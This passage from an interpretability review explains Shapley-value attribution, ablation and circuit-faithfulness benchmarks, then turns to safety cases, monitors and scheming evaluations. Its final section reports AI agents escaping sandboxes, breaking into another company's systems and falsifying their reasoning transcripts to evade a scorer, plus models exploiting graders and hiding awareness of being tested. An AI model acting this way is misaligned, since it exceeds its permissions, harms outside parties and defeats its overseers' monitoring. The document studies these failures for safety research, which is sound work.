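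Removing C causes a fall of 2 if D is already missing and 0.2 if it isn't, so no experiment on this network would show a fall of 1.1. The correct total also doesn't determine how to split it among the components, since the gradient column also sums to 9.1 with a score of 0 for D.

As with ablation, the replacement value matters: using E's mean instead of 0 lowers its Shapley value on this prompt from 4 to 0.

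### What the average can hide

The formula gives equal total weight to every size of $S$, from the empty set to the set of all other components. The effect of ablating one component of an intact network therefore has a weight of only $1/n$ in that component's Shapley value, and the effect of restoring it alone to a fully ablated network has the same weight. With two components, these are the only cases, so the Shapley value is their average. Adding a third gate to the earlier example of logic gates P and Q shows what this can conceal.

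| Gate | Fall when P is ablated | Rise when only P is restored | Shapley value of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P AND Q | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P OR Q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P XOR Q (exactly one of them) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

P has the same Shapley value in the AND and OR gates, although ablating it changes the output only in the AND gate. In the XOR gate, P's Shapley value is zero even though ablating it always changes the output. A Shapley value of zero is therefore not evidence that a component can be removed safely.

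Redundancy can also dilute the score. If any one of ten identical components is enough to produce the full effect of 2, each has a Shapley value of 0.2. All ten could rank below an unrelated component with a value of 0.3, and a researcher who discards the low-scoring components would lose the whole effect.

### Estimating the value, and what it costs

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset. That takes 32 runs for the invented network and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore sample:

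1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Starting from the intact model, replace them one at a time in that order, and record the output after each replacement.
3. Credit each component with the fall in the output when its turn came.
4. Repeat with new orders and average.

For D, each order gives either 1.8 or 0, so after 100 orders the standard error is 0.09, a tenth of D's value. A thousand orders of 144 heads take 144,000 runs per prompt, compared with 144 for single ablations. The random-subset estimator is similar, and with $p = 0.5$ it estimates the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally.

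KernelSHAP computes the same values by regression. It fits one number per component so that, for each subset $S$, the numbers for its components add up as closely as possible to $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. For C and D, the two numbers must sum to 2 and be as close as possible to 2 and 1.8, which again gives 1.1 and 0.9. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses this method on the inputs of vision-language models, with pieces of the question and the image as the players.

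Many studies save time by leaving out the runs in which most of the network is missing. This makes sense if the model produces nonsense in those runs, but it changes what the average measures. For example, the estimate for D falls from 0.9 to 0.225 if it counts only runs with at most one other component missing. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead saves time by considering only a layer's neighbours, in windows of three to seven layers, which would miss any overlap between distant layers.

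### Neuron Shapley and its successors

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) made the method practical for a large image classifier, Inception-v3, and calculated values for 17,216 filters, which play the role of neurons. They replaced missing filters with their mean outputs, stopped removing filters in each order once the model's accuracy had collapsed, and used a bandit algorithm to concentrate sampling on filters that might belong in the top 100. In a smaller network, the bandit algorithm cut the number of samples about tenfold and gave nearly the same ranking as full sampling (rank correlation 0.988).

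They then removed the top filters together. Removing ten lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters did not change it. Random filters are a weak baseline in a network with so many filters, so the comparisons with other scores are better evidence. Reducing accuracy to chance took 30 filters chosen by Shapley value and about twice as many chosen by neuron conductance, a version of integrated gradients. For four image classes, removing filters chosen by Shapley value also did more damage than removing those chosen by single ablation, weight size or activation size.

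Shapley values can be negative, so they can also identify components that do harm. In a network that classified faces by gender, zeroing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, removed the 18 attention heads with negative values from a multilingual model, which raised its accuracy at labelling Chinese parts of speech from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so less than two-thirds of the gain came from using Shapley values to choose the heads. Removing heads chosen by an unsigned gradient score, which can't separate helpful heads from harmful ones, lowered accuracy to 48.9%.

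Held and Yang stopped each order once fewer than half the heads remained, which moves their values some way towards single ablation.

### Layers and experts in language models

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, compared Shapley values with single ablations in two Llama 3 models and Mixtral 8x7B. They treated the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate components. The top three components held 29% to 37% of the total value on average. Removing one of these could reduce a model to guessing, while removing most others did little damage. The two methods agree partly because the Shapley estimates never removed more than four components at once. The authors argue that this limit inflates the values but keeps their order. The order isn't guaranteed to hold, since D ranks below A in the invented network when no other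 component is missing.

The two methods can differ more when many layers are missing. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that the best pair of layers to delete was not the two that did the least damage when deleted individually. The difference was tiny, a perplexity of 15.43 instead of 15.45, but it grew as they removed more layers. The table gives perplexity on WikiText2, a standard test set, after removing 12 layers from each of three 32-layer models.

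| How the 12 layers were chosen | LLaMA-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each layer once and rank | 304.5 | 244.7 | 15,138.6 |
| Re-test after each removal | 58.1 | 65.9 | 126.9 |
| Estimated Shapley value | 38.1 | 67.9 | 304.5 |

The Shapley ranking was far better than one round of single ablations. It was not consistently better than re-testing after each removal, although it did better on two other test sets with LLaMA-3-8B. Re-testing every remaining layer before each of 12 removals takes 318 runs, while Ding and colleagues measured 8,000 partly ablated models. They then trained a small network to predict the results for other combinations of layers. It explained about 94% of the variance for combinations that kept 18 to 30 layers, like those in its training data, but only 25% when it was tested on five sizes, three of which kept just 12 to 16 layers.

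Sampling combinations without controlling how many layers they kept also gave a worse ranking. Using that ranking to remove nine layers from LLaMA-2-7B gave a perplexity of 60.0, compared with 24.6 for a ranking from samples that kept 18 to 30 layers. So for choosing what to prune, it seems better to average over networks missing about as many components as the final one will be than over networks missing any number of them.

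*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley-style scores for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer has eight experts, which are alternative feed-forward networks, and the model uses two of them for each token. Ablating the experts in a thousand random orders took almost nine days on one A100 GPU. At the same speed, ablating each expert once would take about 13 minutes.

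They ranked the experts by their value for simple arithmetic and tested the ranking on school maths word problems, which the model normally got right about 65% of the time. Removing the top 40 experts reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the bottom 70 reduced it by only 14%. Removing just the bottom five reduced accuracy by 4% on average, so some low-value experts still mattered. The test compared the top of the ranking with the bottom, not with random experts or those chosen by single ablations. It is therefore good evidence that the ranking is informative, but it doesn't show whether the extra nine days improved it.

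### Scores that share only the arithmetic

Some scores described as Shapley values involve no intervention. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts using records of which ones the model tends to select together, and acknowledges that the result is not the exact Shapley value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads with a formula that accounts for pairs. The formula is sound, and gives 1.1 and 0.9 for C and D. But the paper uses it to divide up the entropy of the heads' attention, roughly how unpredictable their most-attended positions are, so the results are activation scores.

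Another common substitute is to train a probe on a model's activations and then analyse the probe with SHAP, a family of methods for calculating Shapley values of a classifier's inputs. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) does this with a classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. This is fast because it never reruns the language model. Calculating Shapley values on the language model directly, using a thousand random orders of 32,768 SAE latents, would take nearly 33 million runs per sentence. But SHAP values describe how the probe uses the activations, and the language model may use them differently.

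Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, checked SHAP values by ablation. Their classifier predicted whether StarCoder2, a family of programming models, would complete a piece of Java code correctly. They zeroed the heads with the most positive SHAP values, which they associated with correct completions, and separately those with the most negative. In both cases, removing a few heads improved accuracy, and removing too many left no correct completions. Accuracy declined more gradually when they removed random heads or heads with SHAP values near zero. The size of the values therefore helped to find influential heads, but their sign did not predict whether a head helped or hurt. The largest gain was 271 completions out of 2,000, but the model had originally got half of those 2,000 test cases wrong, so the gain would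 probably be smaller on ordinary code.

### SHAP on sparse autoencoder latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran a similar check on SAE latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then scored the latents by SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the latent's distance from its average. To measure real effects, they increased one latent at a time at the last token and recorded the change in the language model's logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The main test covered 116 latents.

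| Rank correlation | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Between the three methods | 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| With the size of the measured effect | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| With its direction | −0.05 | −0.16 to −0.03 |

The perfect agreement in the linear column is a matter of algebra. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on latent $j$, all three methods reduce to

$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

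where $\mu_j$ is the latent's average over a background set of 100 sentences. Three methods can therefore agree exactly and still fail to predict whether a latent pushes the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The methods also share their inputs, probe and background set in the other column, where agreement of up to 0.80 went with much weaker links to the measured effects. Agreement between methods shows that they respond to similar things. It does not validate any of them.

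The formula also suggests why the direction was lost. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each latent's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. This average equals the latent's weight times the difference between its mean on those sentences and its mean on the background set. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly noise. If a latent's weight is 2 and its mean is 0.50 on the test sentences and 0.48 on the background set, its score is 0.04. A different background sample with a mean of 0.53 would change the score to −0.06. The neural-network probe's SHAP values should also cancel when averaged, because swapping a sentence with a background sentence reverses the sign of every value.

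The linear probe's weights, without any SHAP calculation, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects, so the probe contained information about direction that the averaging removed. Scores for individual sentences kept a little of it, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active latents.

Another part of the gap may arise because the attributions explain the probes, while the effects are measured in the language model. Even a perfect explanation of a probe could predict those effects badly if GPT-2's later layers use different latents than the probe does. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because people use such attributions to draw conclusions about the language model. The comparison is a fair test of that practice, but testing Shapley values in general would require calculating them for the language model's own logit difference.

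They also edited sentences so they would know what had changed. In 100 pairs, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then measured how often a latent whose activation had changed scored above one whose activation had not. Guessing would give 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The language model's output moved in the expected direction for 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the deletions did affect the model.

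Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many latents, each of which changes too little to detect. Position may also have contributed, because an inserted word always came just before the final full stop, next to the only token they scored, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Either way, a low score on this kind of test is poor evidence that a latent was not involved in the change.

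### When the extra runs are worthwhile

Changing the metric can also address apparent overlap, and it takes less computation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied vision-language models whose prior knowledge conflicted with what an image showed. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer. Single ablations still shifted the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so measuring logits revealed much of the effect one head at a time, whereas counting changed answers made the heads look highly redundant.

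If components still overlap on a continuous metric, computing exact Shapley values is practical for a shortlist, since ten components need 1,024 runs per prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measured all 31 non-empty subsets of each selected set of five heads. The same runs give each head's individual effect, the loss from removing it last, and its Shapley-style contribution. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which takes only eight combinations.

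When the rest of the network is left intact, Shapley values divide only the joint effect of the shortlisted components. A backup component outside the shortlist can still hide part of that effect through self-repair. The values will then sum exactly to the measured effect, even though it understates the true one.

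## Test the selected components together

Patching each component on a shortlist shows what it does alone, but most claims about circuits concern what the components do together, for example that 26 particular heads complete the name. The individual effects don't add up to the joint effect, so the set needs its own test. Researchers usually keep the top components, ablate all the others and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

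### Why single effects do not add up

In the invented network, ablating C and D together lowers F by 1.8 more than their separate effects add up to. That difference is an interaction, which belongs to the pair and to neither member. For a larger set $S$, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

$$I(S) = \sum_{n \in S} I(n) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \geq 2}} \sigma_T$$

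where $I(S)$ is the fall in the output when the experimenter patches everything in $S$ at once, and $\sigma_T$ is the part of a subset's joint effect that its single effects and smaller interactions leave unexplained. A set of 26 heads has 26 single effects and about 67 million possible interactions.

Interactions are positive when components back each other up and negative when one works through another. Both occur in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. The heads that detect the repeated name pass their result to the heads that steer attention. All 36 pairs across these two groups had negative interactions, because removing either head already disables part of what the other does. Head 11.2 is a backup for the main name-copying heads. It is harmful in the intact model, where ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.36, but ablating it after those heads are removed lowers the difference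 by 0.24.

The interactions can be larger than some of the effects a researcher wants to measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the published circuit together, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is working, so patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is disabled, they push the model towards the wrong name, and patching them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

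### The faithfulness ratio and its two areas

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit keeps its activations:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. For the 26 heads, the numerator is 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 and the denominator is 3.68, so $f$ is 0.61 if heads are the only components that count.

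A larger circuit usually scores higher, so one value of $f$ says little about the method that found the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. They then compute two areas, with $k$ as the fraction of edges kept:

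$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how much performance the circuit recovers, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's in either direction, and 0 is best.

CPR and CMD can disagree because $f$ has no upper limit. A circuit that omits the components that reduce support for the right answer will favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half. CPR is then 1, as it would be for a circuit that matches the model at every size, while CMD is 0.5. Mueller and colleagues build different circuits for the two measures, choosing the edges with the most positive scores for CPR and the edges with the largest absolute scores for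 CMD.

### What the benchmark found

The table gives distances (CMD) on name completion, where lower is better.

| Method | What the edge scores use | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | Similarity between activations | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching | One gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
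| Uniform gradient sampling | A mask trained over all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |
| Exact edge patching | Each edge's measured effect | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |

Random circuits score about 0.75 because they recover almost nothing until half the edges are present, and their recovery then rises to 1 as the circuit becomes the whole model. The measure is an area, so the range from 50% to 100% of edges gets half the weight, and circuits below 10%, which are the ones most people want, get a tenth.

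The information flow routes method doesn't intervene on the model. It takes the vector that a component reads and credits an earlier component if subtracting that component's output from the vector leaves little behind. This identifies what a component receives but, like the activation scores, doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. In Llama-3.1 the method did worse than random edges. On arithmetic in the same model it did better than random edges, with a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.75, but still much worse than gradient methods, which scored 0.01 or less.

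Some differences in the benchmark results come from its scoring method. Mueller and colleagues evaluate every circuit with counterfactual replacements, and attribution patching on GPT-2 did much worse when its importance scores came from mean replacements (0.29). They also count a kept neuron as a share of all the edges leaving its layer or head, which helps explain why attribution patching on neurons scored 0.38.

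### Why exact patching can do worse than an estimate

Exact edge patching was the best method in GPT-2 but among the worst in Qwen-2.5. Attribution patching, a rough estimate of the same single-edge effects, came much closer to the full model in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done poorly there because it took so long that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it scores each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

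Adding one more component, G, to the invented network illustrates the second reason. G adds 0.5 to F independently of the others, which brings F to 9.6. The single-ablation scores are all correct, but they rank G above C, so the top three are E, B and G, which together recover 7.5. Integrated gradients with all components moved together gives C a score of 2, so its top three are E, B and C, a better set that recovers 9.

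It is unclear which reason matters more. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads in three models on five tasks. Heads are few enough to patch exactly on many examples. Under these conditions, exact patching had an average faithfulness score of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for attribution patching and 0.48 for integrated gradients. Their own method, JuntaLearner, learns its ranking by patching whole sets of heads, and it also averaged 0.59 with one fixed configuration per model. Scoring components separately therefore seems to reduce faithfulness very little, which suggests that the shortage of examples matters more.

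Results from the benchmark's small artificial model suggest otherwise. Mueller and colleagues trained this model to contain a known circuit, so they could check how often a method ranked a true edge above a false one. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time. Noise from too few examples would move that figure towards 50%, so it would not explain a result this far below 50%. Rerunning exact edge patching on Qwen-2.5 with as many examples as the gradient methods had would help settle the question.

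### The shared task and the leaderboard

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop opened the benchmark to outside teams, and three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) singles out two ideas as effective.

The first was ensembling, in which one team averaged the edge scores from attribution patching, two forms of integrated gradients and a trained mask. On name completion in GPT-2, the averaged scores reached a CPR of 2.43 on the private test set, compared with 1.89 for integrated gradients alone and 2.39 for exact patching.

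The second was to drop edges with unstable signs. An edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so another team rescored the edges on resampled data and removed those whose sign kept changing. They also made two changes to how they selected edges, so the result doesn't show the filter's effect alone. The combined method's distances were within 0.01 of those for integrated gradients in eight of nine settings on the private test set. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. There was little room left for improvement on CMD, and the filter's benefit looks modest.

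As of September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranked first on CPR, with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one score per edge by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring edges, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the original answer. One training run therefore produces a ranking that researchers can use to select a circuit of any size.

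But an average of 5.6 means that these circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model they are supposed to explain. Arora and colleagues point out that the logit difference has no upper bound and that CPR gives small circuits little weight. *Slaying the Hydra* compared the method's released circuits with JuntaLearner's in the benchmark's twelve settings and found that most of the lead in CPR came from overshoot. Its figures imply an average distance from the model of 0.92 for the released circuits and 0.24 for JuntaLearner's. The comparison comes from a competitor, and Arora and colleagues trained for performance, not for closeness to the model. But a distance of 0.92 is no better than that of random edges in the original benchmark, so the top place on the CPR leaderboard does not indicate the most accurate account of how these models work.

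### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

CMD penalises overshoot, but like every score of this kind, it tests a circuit under conditions that never occur in normal use. Ablating everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined whether this leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

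One study compared pairs of circuits of equal size that the same discovery method had found for the same task. It measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its distribution of predictions matched the full model's, then counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. Across four discovery methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

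Some of this disagreement is harmless. The two measures would sometimes disagree in any case, because a distribution can move closer to the model's while the top answer changes. The second measure also comes from an ablated model. When Geng and colleagues made their own pairs by editing published circuits, and replaced outside signals with activations from other prompts, the reversals lowered agreement by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average.

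Zero ablation, by contrast, raised the share of reversals from 4.4% to 53.4% on a task about comparing years, so faithfulness chose between circuits about as well as chance. The circuit it preferred agreed with the model 25.5 points less often on average. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent reversals they had selected, the preference flipped back in 96, which is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem.

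### Consistency and specificity

A circuit may also be faithful because it contains components that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked components by integrated gradients or relevance patching and took the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

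They measured consistency as the share of a typical example's list that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing the accuracy lost from zeroing the task's own circuit with the accuracy lost from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Circuits made of | Scored by | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost to the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
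| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples. SAE latents showed a similar trade-off in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them. They were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

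The overlap consists largely of MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Excluding these shared components from the circuits before testing did not usually help, because ablating the remaining components damaged other tasks about as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating the remaining components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

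Whole components may be more task-specific than these figures suggest, because some of the overlap comes from the scoring method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested attention heads but not MLPs. They measured specificity as the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks, with 1 as the ideal score. Heads chosen by exact patching averaged 0.47, and those chosen by integrated gradients averaged 0.29. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top heads for different tasks overlapped by 28% under integrated gradients and 12% under exact patching. A researcher who finds the same components behind every behaviour should check them with exact patching before concluding that the model reuses them.

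### What a faithful circuit leaves open

A network can have more than one faithful circuit. In the original invented network, keeping B, C and E gives an output of 9.0 out of 9.1, and keeping B, D and E gives 8.8. Both circuits are more than 96% faithful, so faithfulness alone can't determine whether C or D is responsible for the output. Rerunning the search on resampled prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did, is a partial safeguard. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes this among its six kinds of test, along with a comparison against random circuits of the same size.

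A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. Ablating B, C and E leaves an output of 1.9 because D takes over from C, so a developer who disabled this 99% faithful circuit would leave a fifth of the behaviour in place. Ablating the circuit while keeping everything else intact reveals such gaps. The two tests favour different circuits. Across the fifteen combinations of model and task in *Slaying the Hydra*, Matryoshka attribution's circuits were more faithful than those from JuntaLearner's default setting in eight, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in twelve. Matryoshka attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself.

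The result also holds only for the prompts and replacements used to obtain it. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues used replacement prompts with three unrelated names, one of the heads that help detect a repeated name in GPT-2 small had the second-largest effect. When they used prompts that only swapped the two names, that head and the three others of its type dropped out of the top 26. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so patching from it leaves most of these heads' signal in place.

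Testing a circuit on new kinds of prompt also needs a baseline, such as the score of a circuit found on those prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit found on name-completion sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit of the same size found on the three-person sentences scored −0.85 on them. Neither circuit explained the behaviour even on the sentences it was found on, so the first circuit's lower score on three-person sentences is weak evidence that GPT-2 handles the two kinds of sentence differently.

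## See which interpretability claims safety documents now rest on

A wrong account of how GPT-2 small completes names does little harm, but an interpretability error can do more when a developer cites the result to help justify releasing a model. Anthropic now cites results for this purpose in its system cards, the long test reports it publishes with new models. Its main evidence that a model is safe is the model's behaviour in tests, and it uses interpretability largely to find out how far to trust that behaviour.

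### What a safety case is made of

The formal version of such a justification is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

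A safety case starts with a claim, which needs limits. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two limits. The system boundary separates the parts the designer is responsible for from everything around them, and the operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe. An argument then breaks the claim into smaller claims that evidence can support, and relies on assumptions for whatever the evidence doesn't establish.

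Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives an example of the smaller claims. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. It argues that a developer must be able to say four things about attempts by a model to subvert its own developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
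3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a year without a recorded attempt is good evidence only if someone would have noticed an attempt. The second depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in real use, which it may not do if it recognises a test.

### Where interpretability can enter

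Interpretability can contribute to a safety argument by detecting a hidden state, explaining a behaviour, or supporting a claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

Detection needs the least causal evidence. If a monitor only has to flag transcripts in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, it can be judged by its accuracy on new transcripts, and an activation score may be good enough. Explanations need more evidence because they make causal claims. To test the claim "The model deleted the log because it wanted to hide its mistake", researchers have to change the supposed motive inside the model and see whether it still deletes the log.

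Claims that a model lacks some mechanism are the hardest to support. A search that finds no deceptive mechanism is good evidence only if it would probably have found one that existed. Ablating one component at a time can miss backups that become active only when another component is removed, and even when a random sample of the components scored as unimportant shows no effects, some of the unsampled ones may matter.

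### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. Ideally, this would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

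卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, lists what the documentation should cover. Developers should review training data, repair tasks that a model could cheat on, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They should isolate the model in a secure environment and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. They should run monitors that catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour, and training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

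This account doesn't require a developer to read a model's activations, although a monitor could read them. OpenAI does want researchers to investigate serious incidents with targeted ablation or resampling experiments. Since the aim is to explain how training produced the misbehaviour, these experiments seem to change the training process (for instance, by leaving out part of the data) rather than components of the finished model.

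OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists four protections: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For models in internal use, OpenAI plans to test alignment and monitor behaviour closely. Evidence from activations could inform either the testing or the monitoring, but it is not one of the four protections.

### An investigation that relied on transcripts

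An incident in July 2026 shows how much can depend on what a model writes. OpenAI's agents were running a cybersecurity benchmark when they escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog essay (Henry, 2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

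The agents had researched how to edit or delete those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better attempts it had missed. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words in either.

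A word search cannot prove that nobody looked inside the model. But METR reported that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers could not either. Researchers who cannot query a model cannot run an ablation on it, however good their tools are. OpenAI maintains that its current monitor of written reasoning would have detected the early activity more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

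### Features with names

Anthropic publishes much more about model internals. For its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was experimenting with what it described as practical tools for investigating behaviour: SAE latents, attribution graphs (maps of how a model's features influence one another) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations).

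*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attributions to find the causally important latents. The latents the summary lists include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

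A gradient attribution is a proxy score, so "causally important" here is a prediction about what an intervention would do. That prediction may well be good, since Guo, Li and Chen found such scores reliable for ablating single latents, though much less reliable for large steering steps. The latents' names are weaker evidence because they describe what a latent seems to represent, and Arad and colleagues found few latents that both responded to a concept and strongly promoted it in the output.

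Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, reports in its summary that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. The card covers unspoken awareness of misbehaviour under automated monitoring of activations, so the claim is that awareness was detected. This could be true even if the awareness had no influence on what the model did. To test whether awareness restrains the model, Anthropic would have to change that awareness and see whether the model's actions change.

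### Awareness of being graded

Anthropic did intervene on a related state it calls grader awareness, the model's recognition that something will score its work. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's guide to the same card, reports that in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, with 6% actively exploitative. The model almost never mentioned this awareness.

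How seriously to take the 24% depends on the detector's error rates. With invented rates, suppose that the detector fires on 80% of episodes with the awareness and on 20% of those without it. If $p$ is the true share of aware episodes, then

$$0.8p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.24$$

and $p$ is only about 7%. A detector with few false alarms would put the true share much closer to 24%, or above it.

The steering experiment avoids some of this uncertainty because it weakens the state and measures what changes. Anthropic found that steering against grader awareness altered how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. According to Digital Applied, the awareness affected presentation, such as hedging and phrases like "as you asked", but not the code itself. This is causal evidence for a fairly modest claim. Anthropic also found that grader awareness rose during training and was lower in deployment settings,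 so its effects on ordinary users may be smaller than its prevalence in training suggests.

### Inhibiting the suspicion of a test

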